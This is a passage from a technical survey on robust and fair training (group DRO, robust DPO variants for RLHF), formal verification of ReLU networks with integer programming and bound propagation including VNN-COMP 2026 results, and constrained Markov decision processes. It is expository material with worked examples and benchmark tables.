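
They also compared group DRO with the much simpler method of sampling each group equally often. The table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, for each method at its best settings. The MultiNLI task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words like "never" are a misleading clue.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
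|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Equal sampling achieves most of the gain on the two image datasets and none on MultiNLI. But Badr Youbi Idrissi and co-workers later reported, in 2021, that simply balancing the data, by reweighting or by discarding examples from large groups, matched the best specialized methods on similar benchmarks.

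Sagawa and colleagues proved that when losses are convex, the model with the lowest worst-group loss is also optimal under some fixed weighting of the groups. In the two-group example, any weight above one-seventh on the small group selects model B. Without convexity, such a weighting may not exist. Suppose one model has losses of 0 and 1 on two groups, another has 1 and 0, and a compromise has 0.6 on both. Whatever the weights, one of the first two models has a weighted average loss of at most 0.5, so weighted training never selects the compromise. Group DRO is therefore the more general method, but its advantage over balanced data is small on common benchmarks.

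### From groups of pictures to groups of people

Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons, so a group's influence depends on how many comparisons it supplied. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) describes this as a flaw in the training procedure that disadvantages minorities even when their preferences are consistent.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved a lower bound on how much worse a group does under a single shared reward model than under its own. The bound grows as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. They instead learn a separate reward model for each group, then train the language model to maximize the reward of the worst-off group. They took this principle from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, so only part of the credit for the max-min form belongs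 to OR.

The method has trouble with the small groups it should help most. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated one of the method's experiments, in which a majority prefers positive film reviews and a minority prefers concise ones. The minority reached rough parity only when it supplied about 20% of the data. With fewer comparisons, the minority's reward model was too inaccurate to be a useful target. Their own method reduces the problem by learning from everyone's data what the groups have in common.

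Other researchers modified direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO's loss on one comparison is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The margin m measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, so σ(m) is in effect the probability the model assigns to the recorded preference.

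Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, gave each group more weight as its losses rose, as in group DRO. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The method improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences in loss between countries. They acknowledge that it has no significant advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

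### Pessimism and unknown groups

Group DRO can be too cautious, because it guards against the case where every user belongs to the worst-served group. In the two-group example, a planner who is sure that the small group will stay below one-seventh of users would do better on average with model A. The usual remedy is a smaller ambiguity set, or a compromise between the average and the worst group. Ramesh and colleagues offer such a compromise but leave open how to set it. The objection is much weaker if the aim is fairness rather than forecasting who the users will be, because the small group's loss of 0.9 is a problem whatever its share of users.

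Optimizing for the worst case can also make learning slower. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) proved that the error in their robust method's parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. The rate for plain DPO is n^(−1/2). Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes 16 times as much data with the robust method, compared with 4 times as much with plain DPO, although a better proof might narrow the gap.

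A more practical obstacle is that the groups must be known. Sagawa and colleagues assume that every training example has a group label, so somebody must decide in advance which groups matter. Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups by alternately assigning annotators to groups and refitting each group's reward model. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues use no groups and instead build KL and Wasserstein sets around the whole dataset. On a model with 8 billion parameters, their KL version raised an instruction-following score from 0.62 to as much as 0.75, but a multistep reasoning score fell from 0.44 to 0.36 or less.

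Evidence from October 2026 is not encouraging for either approach on its own. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) sorted preference data into six clusters of similar text and changed the mix of clusters at test time. On a half-billion-parameter model, reweighting the clusters raised worst-group accuracy only from 76.15% to 76.76%. Adding protection against altered prompts and flipped preferences raised it to 81.65%. On a 1-billion-parameter model, cluster reweighting scored 83.39% and the Wasserstein method 80.86%, both below plain DPO's 83.44%. One possible reason is that clusters of similar text need not match groups of people with different preferences.

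### When the labels are wrong

Giving more weight to examples with high losses will also give more weight to mistakes in the data. Suppose a model correctly gives 95% probability to the better of two answers. Its loss is 0.05 if the label is right and 3.0 if the label is reversed. The KL version of DPO weights each comparison in proportion to e^(loss/τ), so with τ = 1 the mislabeled comparison gets 19 times the weight of a correctly labeled one. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues used values of τ between 0.005 and 0.1, which magnify such differences far more.

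Statisticians usually treat outliers in the opposite way from worst-case optimization. Kuhn and colleagues note that optimizing for the best distribution in an ambiguity set, instead of the worst, reproduces many standard estimators for contaminated data.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) lets the adversary change only the preferences, and allows smaller changes where annotators agree. If a share q of annotators prefers one answer, the adversary can shift q by at most √(ρq(1 − q)). With ρ = 0.1, an even split can move from 0.5 to 0.34 or 0.66, a share of 0.9 can fall only to about 0.81, and a unanimous vote cannot move. The worst case has a simple formula, so the method takes little more computation than DPO. In effect, it penalizes the model for being confident where annotators are divided.

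They tested it on a planning task based on data from ARMMAN, a nonprofit that sends health messages to mothers by phone. Health workers can make only a few live calls each week. A planner states a priority, such as young and low-income mothers, and a language model turns it into a reward function that determines whom to call. For each of 190 priorities, the researchers used GPT-4o mini to produce 20 candidate functions and simulated the resulting calls. The same model then judged 50 pairs of candidates for each priority, ten times per pair, which gave a value of q for each of 9,500 pairs.

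The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on these data, once with the data unchanged and once after flipping each preference with probability 0.3. They compared their method with plain DPO and with Dr. DPO, a variant from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) that adds one line of code to guard against noisy data. The score is how often the judge preferred the calls produced by the trained model's function to those produced by a function in the training data.

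| Training labels | Plain DPO | Dr. DPO | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| Flipped with probability 0.3 | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

Robustness lowered scores by about 20 points with the original labels and raised them by about 19 with the corrupted ones. The size of these effects is doubtful because both robust methods scored much higher with corrupted labels than with the original ones. Noise should not improve a method, so chance or quirks of the judge probably explain part of the result.

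On UltraFeedback, a general benchmark, the differences were small. With a flip probability of 0.3, plain DPO won 28.2% of comparisons and the new method won between 27.0% and 27.8%, depending on ρ. At 0.6, the new method led by at most 2.3 points, but most labels were then flipped, so a method could gain simply by learning less from them.

Repeated votes show where annotators disagree, but not why. In a vote of seven to three, the three may have been careless, or they may belong to a group that wants something else. Kim and colleagues' method makes the model less confident in both cases. Group methods could serve the three, but only if someone recorded which group they belong to or we can infer it from their other answers.

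## Checking neural networks with integer programming

Training a network to resist attacks, or to do better on the group it serves worst, makes failures less common but does not show that none remain. In verification, an engineer states a property, such as that changing each pixel by up to 0.1 will never alter the label the network gives a particular picture, and a program tries to prove that the property holds for every permitted input.

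The standard approach treats this as an optimization problem. Let f(x) be the margin by which the network satisfies the property on input x, so that a negative value is a violation. The verifier has to

minimize f(x) over all permitted inputs x.

If the minimum is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. Otherwise the property holds everywhere. An attack like projected gradient descent (PGD) can show only that the minimum is at most some value. Proving the property requires showing that the minimum is at least zero, which relaxations can do. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the property or finds a counterexample, while an incomplete verifier may stop without an answer.

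### Encoding a network exactly

Most verification work concerns networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit sums its weighted inputs to get a number x and outputs y = max(0, x). The unit is off when x is negative and passes x on unchanged when x is positive. The rest of the network is linear, so a linear program could describe the whole network exactly if not for the kink in each unit's output at x = 0.

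A binary variable a, equal to 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, takes care of the kink. Suppose x is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. Four inequalities then describe the unit:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the third inequality gives y ≤ 0, so y must be 0. The fourth then has no effect, because x − l is never negative. If a = 1, the fourth becomes y ≤ x, so y must equal x, and the third has no effect because x never exceeds u. Writing these inequalities for every unit, together with the linear layers and the limits on the input, turns verification into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP).

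To get a relaxation, the solver lets a take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating a from the last two inequalities leaves

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

which is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, it encloses the kinked graph of the unit in a triangle.

A network with two units is enough to show the procedure. Its input x lies between −1 and 2, and its output is y₁ − y₂, where y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(x − 1) are the outputs of the two units. The task is to prove that the network's output never exceeds 1. The crudest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the range of each quantity. Since y₁ is at most 2 and y₂ is at least 0, this method proves only that the output is at most 2. It ignores that both units depend on the same x.

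The linear relaxation allows y₁ to be as high as 2(x + 1)/3 and requires y₂ to be at least 0 and at least x − 1. The difference y₁ − y₂ is largest at x = 1, where y₁ = 4/3 and y₂ = 0, so the relaxation proves only that the output is at most 4/3. At that point a = 2/3 for the first unit, which would mean the unit is two-thirds on.

Branch and bound therefore splits on the first unit:

- If it is off, then y₁ = 0, and the output is at most 0.
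- If it is on, then y₁ = x. Since y₂ ≥ x − 1, the output is at most x − (x − 1) = 1.

The output is at most 1 in both cases, which completes the proof. The solver did not need to split on the second unit. A network with n undecided units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, so verification is practical only when relaxations let the solver rule out most of them without checking each one separately.

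The quality of the relaxation depends on l and u. If the solver used −2 and 2 as the bounds for the first unit, instead of −1 and 2, the relaxation would prove only a limit of 1.5. With −10 and 10, the limit would be 5.5. Tight bounds can also remove a binary variable. If x were at least 0.5, for example, the first unit would always be on, and the linear program would prove the limit of 1 without splitting.

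### The first practical verifiers

*Reluplex* (2017) presented a solver that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods. The solver came from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, but it builds on Dantzig's simplex method, and its name combines "ReLU" with "simplex". According to *DeepSafe* (2017), the solver satisfies the linear constraints first and deals with the ReLUs only when it has to, so it can often ignore many of them. If it had to consider every ReLU as both on and off, the number of cases would quickly become exponential, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains.

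The main test in *Reluplex* (2017) was ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The version that researchers verify has 45 networks with 300 units each. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation and scores five possible advisories. The system suits verification because engineers can write its requirements as inequalities on a few inputs and outputs. Some of the original checks took days, and some never finished. Verifiers are much better now. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks in that year's competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

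Other researchers encoded ReLU networks directly as mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs). Alessio Lomuscio and Lalit Maganti did so in 2017, and Matteo Fischetti, an operations researcher, published similar work with Jason Jo in 2018. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) made the approach fast enough for image classifiers. Most of the speedup came from presolve, in which the solver simplifies a problem before the main search.

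Their verifier first finds bounds for each unit by interval arithmetic. If these already show that the unit is always on or always off, it moves on. Only if the sign is still open does it solve linear programs to get tighter bounds. It also computes the bounds separately for each picture, using the fact that only small changes to that picture are allowed. To measure what each feature contributed, Tjeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and checked a classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel:

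| Feature removed | Mean time per picture | Pictures that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 s | 0% |
| Trying interval arithmetic first | 7.8 s | 0% |
| Bounds specific to the picture | 58.0 s | 0.47% |
| Separate values for l and u | 4,598 s | 3.0% |

The third row excludes an initial hour spent computing bounds that all the pictures can share. In the last row, the verifier used the larger of the two bounds in both directions, as most earlier MILP verifiers did, although Fischetti and Jo had already used separate values.

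Tjeng and colleagues determined that this classifier's exact adversarial error was 4.38%. Of the 10,000 test pictures, 438 were misclassified or could be made so by a permitted change, and the verifier proved that no permitted change could cause an error on the other 9,562. The PGD attack had found errors on only 4.11%, and the best earlier proof had shown only that the error was at most 5.82%. The gap between PGD's figure and the exact one grew with the size of the permitted change. On a network of the same design with changes of up to 0.4, PGD found errors on 39.22% of pictures, while the exact figure was 48.98%, so relying on PGD would have overestimated that network's robustness by almost ten percentage points.

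The verifier was also two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that would alter a digit's label, although the timings for Reluplex came from another group's paper. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues checked had 107,496 units, far more than any complete verifier had handled before. The solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. However, the network misclassified 72.93% of the pictures even when they were unaltered, so it was of little use as a classifier.

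The difficulty of verifying a network depends less on its size than on how many units could be either on or off for the permitted inputs. One MNIST network had 48,064 units, but on average only 312 were undecided for a given picture. Training made a large difference between two networks of the same design, with 4,804 units each. The one trained to be easy to certify had 121 undecided units on average and took 3.5 seconds per picture, while the one trained against PGD had 546 and took 136 seconds.

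### Tighter encodings

The triangle is the best possible relaxation of a unit if nothing is known except the range of its weighted sum. The solver also knows the range of each separate input, and the standard encoding makes no use of that. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, give a small example. A unit has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5). The sum lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so the standard encoding includes

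y ≤ 0.5a and y ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1.5a.

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the true output is 0, but with a = 1/2 the relaxation allows 0.25. Adding the inequality y ≤ x₂ − 0.5a rules this out. The inequality holds when the unit is off, because x₂ is never negative. It also holds when the unit is on, because x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is at most x₂ − 0.5 whenever x₁ is at most 1.

A unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ inequalities of this kind, one for each subset of its inputs, which is too many to list. Anderson and colleagues showed how to find the most violated one in time proportional to n. The solver can therefore start with the standard encoding and add inequalities, known as cutting planes, only when the relaxation's solution violates them. In tests on MNIST networks, this sometimes sped up Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, by orders of magnitude. The full set of inequalities gives the tightest relaxation of a single unit,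 but combining these relaxations does not give the tightest relaxation of a whole network.

In *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) divide a unit's inputs into groups and treat each group as a single input. More groups give a tighter relaxation but a larger program.

This work is directly linked to operations research. Juan Pablo Vielma, who helped develop the stronger encodings, had published a survey of MILP formulation techniques in 2015. Tjeng and colleagues cite that survey to explain why tight bounds shorten solving times.

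### From general solvers to graphics processors

Integer programming solvers quickly become impractical as networks grow. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) found that the solvers' running times grew exponentially with the number of binary variables. A solver also has to solve a linear program for every case it considers, and general linear programming software makes poor use of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which neural networks run. The leading verifiers have therefore kept branch and bound but replaced most of the linear programs with bound propagation, which takes less computation.

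Bound propagation puts one straight line above each unit's graph and one below it, then combines the lines layer by layer. In the two-unit example, the line above the first unit is 2(x + 1)/3. For the second unit, any line α(x − 1) with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays below the graph. The output is therefore at most

2(x + 1)/3 − α(x − 1).

This is a straight line in x, so its maximum over the range is at x = −1 or x = 2. With α = 0 or α = 1 the maximum is 2, no better than interval arithmetic. With α = 2/3 it is 4/3, the same bound the linear program gives. Every choice of α gives a valid bound, just as any prices that satisfied the dual's constraints gave a valid limit on the solvent plant's profit. The verifier can therefore improve α by gradient steps and stop whenever the bound is good enough.

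This is the α in α,β-CROWN, a verifier developed by a team led by researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The β stands for Lagrange multipliers on the constraints that branching adds, such as "this unit is on". Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, so a GPU can process many branches at once.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, describe a recent addition that works entirely with such multipliers. Suppose two inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the verifier needs a lower bound on 2x₁ + x₂. Without further information the bound is −3. Now suppose branching has added the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. With a price β on violating it, the lower bound becomes

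−|2 − β| − |1 − β|, for any β of at least 0.

The best values of the multiplier β lie between 1 and 2 and raise the bound to −1, which is exact. Because the expression changes slope only at β = 1 and β = 2, the program can find the best value by checking those two points. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues point out that the one-constraint problem is equivalent to the continuous knapsack problem, a standard problem in operations research.

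In their comparison, a round of these calculations took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds, over 880 times as long, to compute bounds of similar accuracy, even though they stopped it after ten simplex steps. On some benchmarks, the additional tightening cut the number of branches by up to 96%.

General-purpose solvers are no longer central to neural network verification, but their methods are still in use. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses relaxations, branch and bound, and cutting planes. For smaller networks, it still builds the mixed-integer linear program of Tjeng and colleagues, with bounds from its own faster method.

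### Training networks that are easier to certify

Training affects how hard a network is to verify, so developers can train networks to be easier to verify. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter did this with linear-programming duality. For each training picture, they replaced each ReLU with its triangle relaxation and took the dual of the resulting linear program. Any feasible solution of the dual gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and training adjusts the network to lower that bound. Adversarial training instead lowers the loss on the worst picture an attack finds, which may not be the worst one possible. Wong and Kolter's method produced the MNIST network with an exact error of 4.38% and the network with 107,496 units.

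A simpler technique, interval bound propagation, trains a network using the crude bounds from interval arithmetic. These bounds are very loose for an ordinary network, but training can make them tight enough to prove some properties of the network. Several newer methods combine interval bounds with adversarial examples.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, an organizer of VNN-COMP 2026, trained six image classifiers with a method of this combined type. Kaulen then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures per classifier, for up to 1,000 seconds per picture. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no permitted change alters the label. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

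| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
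| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks (about 5%) timed out, using nearly 35 days of computing time. These unfinished checks also make some comparisons impossible. With changes of up to 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but it also has more than twice as many unfinished checks, so it could be the more robust of the two.

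Getting guarantees still means accepting lower accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks certified against changes of up to 8/255 classify about 57% of ordinary pictures correctly, some 36 points below the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench. That gap is large enough to explain why a developer who doesn't strictly need proof would choose adversarial training. The RobustBench model's accuracy under attack is also about twice the certified accuracy of these networks, but the two figures are not strictly comparable, because attacks can overstate robustness and unfinished proofs can understate it.

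### The state of the art in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 compared 13 verifiers on equally priced hardware. The main track had 3,373 checks in 24 benchmarks. Verifiers earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The best tool on each benchmark received 100, so the maximum total was 2,400. The table shows the top four and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that runs PGD and then bound propagation, without branching.

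| Verifier | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the checks. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples but proved little more than a quarter as many properties, which suggests that branching matters mainly for proofs. The comparison probably overstates the effect, because the designers of some benchmarks had removed the cases that simple bound propagation could already prove. The networks that Kaulen trained supplied the hardest of the benchmarks described here. Of its 60 checks, α,β-CROWN settled 38 and Vibecheck 33.

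Vibecheck came second with code written by AI. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines most of the established techniques, including MILP solving and branch and bound on a GPU. Bak had years of experience with verifiers and also helped organize the competition, so the result does not show what someone without that background could achieve.

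Gurobi is still in use. According to their developers' descriptions, six of the 13 verifiers can call it: α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright, ACT and nnenum. ACT and nnenum also work without it, and α,β-CROWN needs it only for certain benchmarks. But the competition's summary table lists Gurobi for only α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and ACT.

The networks ranged from artificial test cases with as few as 100 parameters to VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million. Most of the others had between a few thousand and a few million. Size alone is a poor measure of how hard a network is to check, since some of the VGG-16 checks allow changes to only a single pixel.

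Several benchmarks come from industries where safety matters. Collins Aerospace, an aviation supplier, contributed networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last. The company says it did so because aviation authorities will demand strong assurance before they approve such networks. The properties require, for example, that small errors in the sensor readings change the prediction only a little. Seven verifiers settled all 62 of these checks and found 17 violations. Other benchmarks involve power grids and robot control. They show that engineers in these fields can state useful properties, but not that regulators already accept the proofs. Li and colleagues describe the adoption of neural networks in power grids and other safety-critical areas as slow.

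### How far the proofs can be trusted

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round nearly every number. Rounding affects both the network and the verifier's own calculations, and small errors can accumulate over many layers. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* reports that rounding makes several leading verifiers unsound, meaning that they can report a false statement as proved. Methods that account for rounding exist but are not yet common in this field.

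The competition organizers changed their rules in 2026 because of the same problem. They had accepted counterexamples whose inputs fell slightly outside the stated limits, so one verifier could correctly prove a property while another "disproved" it. Now the input must satisfy the limits exactly. If the network's output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier that found the counterexample keeps its points, but the counterexample does not count against verifiers that claim a proof.

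The right answer to a check is usually unknown, so the organizers accept a claimed proof unless another verifier finds a valid counterexample. Some errors may therefore go undetected. The organizers recorded one wrong or unsupported answer for α,β-CROWN, none for Vibecheck and 94 for NeuralSAT. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Users would then not need to trust the verifier's code, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

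Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so probably no method, however well engineered, can handle all of them efficiently. In November 2026 Sophie Huiberts reported, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, that OpenAI had released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, but this does not remove the need to branch on integer variables. The worst case need not occur in practice, and verifiers have made progress on real networks such as ACAS Xu, but nobody can promise in advance that a particular check will finish.

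### Language models and the missing specification

Language models pose a further difficulty because they use attention, which multiplies quantities that each depend on the input. The network is therefore not piecewise linear, and the ReLU encoding does not describe it exactly. Bound propagation can still handle attention approximately. The competition included two vision transformers, which use attention to classify images, but their designers had to keep them very small, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. They classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

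Memory is another obstacle. Standard bound propagation has to keep all its matrices on one GPU, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. They are adapting techniques that developers use to train large models across many chips.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether small changes to the numbers that represent a text inside GPT-2 could alter the model's prediction of the next token. GPT-2 is a language model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. For 40% of 50 samples, the method certified that no change of up to 0.002 could alter the prediction. Its bounds include a safety factor that the researchers set by sampling. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of samples, but some of the bounds in the tests were wrong. With a factor of 2, the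 researchers found no errors in 450 tests, which is good evidence but weaker than a proof. The 8-billion-parameter models in the preference experiments described earlier are more than 60 times larger than this version of GPT-2, and frontier models are larger still.

Even a verifier that could handle a model of that size would need a set of inputs to check. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which can only query the model may have to try them all. Practical verification therefore needs a set whose structure a program can exploit, such as all the sentences that fit a given pattern.

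One benchmark in the competition, safeNLP, instead verifies a small filter that could screen messages before they reach a chatbot. Marco Casadio, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and co-workers built it around two tasks: recognizing when a user asks whether the chatbot is human, and recognizing medical questions that call for caution. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took sentences that the filter should recognize and generated variants with the same meaning, by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase them.
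2. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, turned each variant into a list of numbers, which they represented with 30 values.
3. They drew the smallest box in this 30-dimensional space that contained all the variants of a sentence.
4. The verifier had to prove that the filter gives the right answer at every point in the box.

The filter has only about 4,000 parameters, so verifiers can analyse it quickly, and the benchmark allows 20 seconds per box. But the proof does not cover Sentence-BERT. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and the box may contain points that correspond to other sentences or to none. The guarantee is exact for points in the box but only approximates a guarantee about meaning, a weakness it shares with adversarial training on embeddings.

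Proofs about language models also lack a precise property to prove. An engineer can write an inequality that rules out a particular ACAS Xu advisory in a particular situation, but nobody can write one for "this answer helps someone cause harm". A developer could train a second network to score harmfulness and verify that the score stays low, but the proof would be only as good as the second network. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), there is no complete mathematical account of robustness for text, and no provable guarantee for most defences, including RLHF. It predicts that verifiers will eventually be able to prove individual properties of models with billions of parameters. Until someone can define harm precisely, evidence about it has to come from testing and from statistical estimates of how often a model fails.

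## Constrained Markov decision processes in simulated control tasks

Verification checks a network after training, usually one output at a time. A robot that acts for hours can also do harm that depends on how often something happens, such as wear on a joint or close passes by people. Engineers can limit the total harm while the robot learns. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP), which adds a cost c(s,a) and a budget d to an ordinary MDP. The cost applies to taking action a in state s and is separate from the reward. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most d.

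### A linear program over visits

Bellman's equation optimizes a single total, and a budget on a second total does not fit into it. Operations researchers turned to linear programming instead. Their variables are the occupancy measure ρ(s,a), the share of time the agent spends in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted by γ. The program is to

maximize Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a), subject to

Σₐ ρ(s′,a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) ρ(s,a) for every state s′,

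Σ ρ(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ (1 − γ) d,

with no ρ(s,a) below 0. The probability of starting in state s′ is μ(s′). The equation makes the visits add up, because the agent can be in a state only if it started there or arrived there. The last line is the budget, which the factor 1 − γ converts from a discounted total to an average per step. The solution also gives the policy: in state s, choose action a with probability ρ(s,a) divided by the sum of ρ over all actions in s.

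Linear programs for ordinary MDPs date from 1960. Cyrus Derman's 1970 book on MDPs had a chapter on adding constraints, which later work built on. The method then worked only if no fixed policy could trap the process in one of several separate sets of states. *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, in the journal *Management Science*, removed this restriction with a decomposition technique co-invented by Dantzig. Arie Hordijk and Lodewijk Kallenberg, at Leiden University, developed the linear programs further from the late 1970s. AI researchers usually cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book, which treats problems such as limiting delays in a network while keeping its throughput high.

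Arizona used the approach to plan road maintenance. According to *20/30 Hindsight*, the state's system models how pavement wears and uses linear programming to find the cheapest way to keep the network at specified standards. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* reports that the system covered 7,400 miles of highway and saved $14 million in its first year, 1980–81, almost a third of the road preservation budget.

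### Why the best policy may randomize

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The fast one earns a reward of 10 but has a cost of 1 because it crosses a busy yard. The slow one earns 4 and has a cost of 0. The robot's average cost per trip must not exceed 0.3. If it takes the fast route on a fraction q of its trips, its average reward is 4 + 6q and its average cost is q. The best choice is therefore q = 0.3, which gives an average reward of 5.8. A robot that always takes the same route must take the slow one to stay within the limit, and earns only 4.

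The multiplier is 6, since raising the budget by 0.1 allows 10% more fast trips and earns another 0.6. As in the solvent plant, a fixed penalty leads to extremes. If the penalty is below 6, the robot always takes the fast route and uses more than three times the budget, and if it is above 6, the robot always takes the slow route.

Larger problems need little randomization. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner, where the number of positive variables is at most the number of constraints. The balance equations provide one constraint per state, which allows for one action in each state, and each budget allows at most one more action. With a single budget, some optimal policy therefore randomizes in at most one state, between two actions.

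### From linear programs to neural networks

The linear program needs known transition probabilities and a variable for every combination of state and action, which rules out a robot with dozens of continuous sensor readings. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, took the constrained MDP from Altman's book and adapted it to neural networks. Their algorithm, CPO, repeats these steps:

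1. Run the current policy and estimate how small changes to it would affect reward and cost.
2. Find the change that most increases the estimated reward while keeping the estimated cost within the budget and the new policy close to the old one, with an average KL divergence of at most δ.
3. Shrink the step if the resulting policy fails these conditions on the sampled data.

If no permitted update can bring an unsafe policy back within the budget, CPO makes an update aimed only at reducing the cost. For step 2, it treats reward and cost as linear and the divergence as quadratic. The dual of this simplified problem has one variable for the divergence and one for each cost, so with a single cost CPO solves for two numbers instead of thousands of network parameters.

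Achiam and colleagues proved that after an exact update of this kind, the expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε measures how much the new choice of actions could change the expected cost in the worst state. The guarantee can be very loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the extra term is 1,400ε. A cost of at most 1 per step can never add up to more than 100 after discounting, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.07.

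The experiments were more encouraging. Simulated robots earned rewards for running in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe zone, or for gathering apples without touching bombs. CPO kept costs close to the limit. The comparison method adjusted its multiplier gradually, as in the solvent plant, and often overshot. A four-legged robot learned to run after about 350 rounds of training, and its costs jumped before the multiplier had adjusted enough. Fixed penalties behaved much as they do in the route example. On the same task, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

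### The right price and the right policy

Gradual multiplier methods also had a theoretical problem, because expected reward is not a concave function of the policy. For such problems, the dual may promise more than any permitted policy can earn. The routes show how this can happen and why randomizing prevents it. At a price λ, no policy within the budget can earn more than

max(10 − λ, 4) + 0.3λ.

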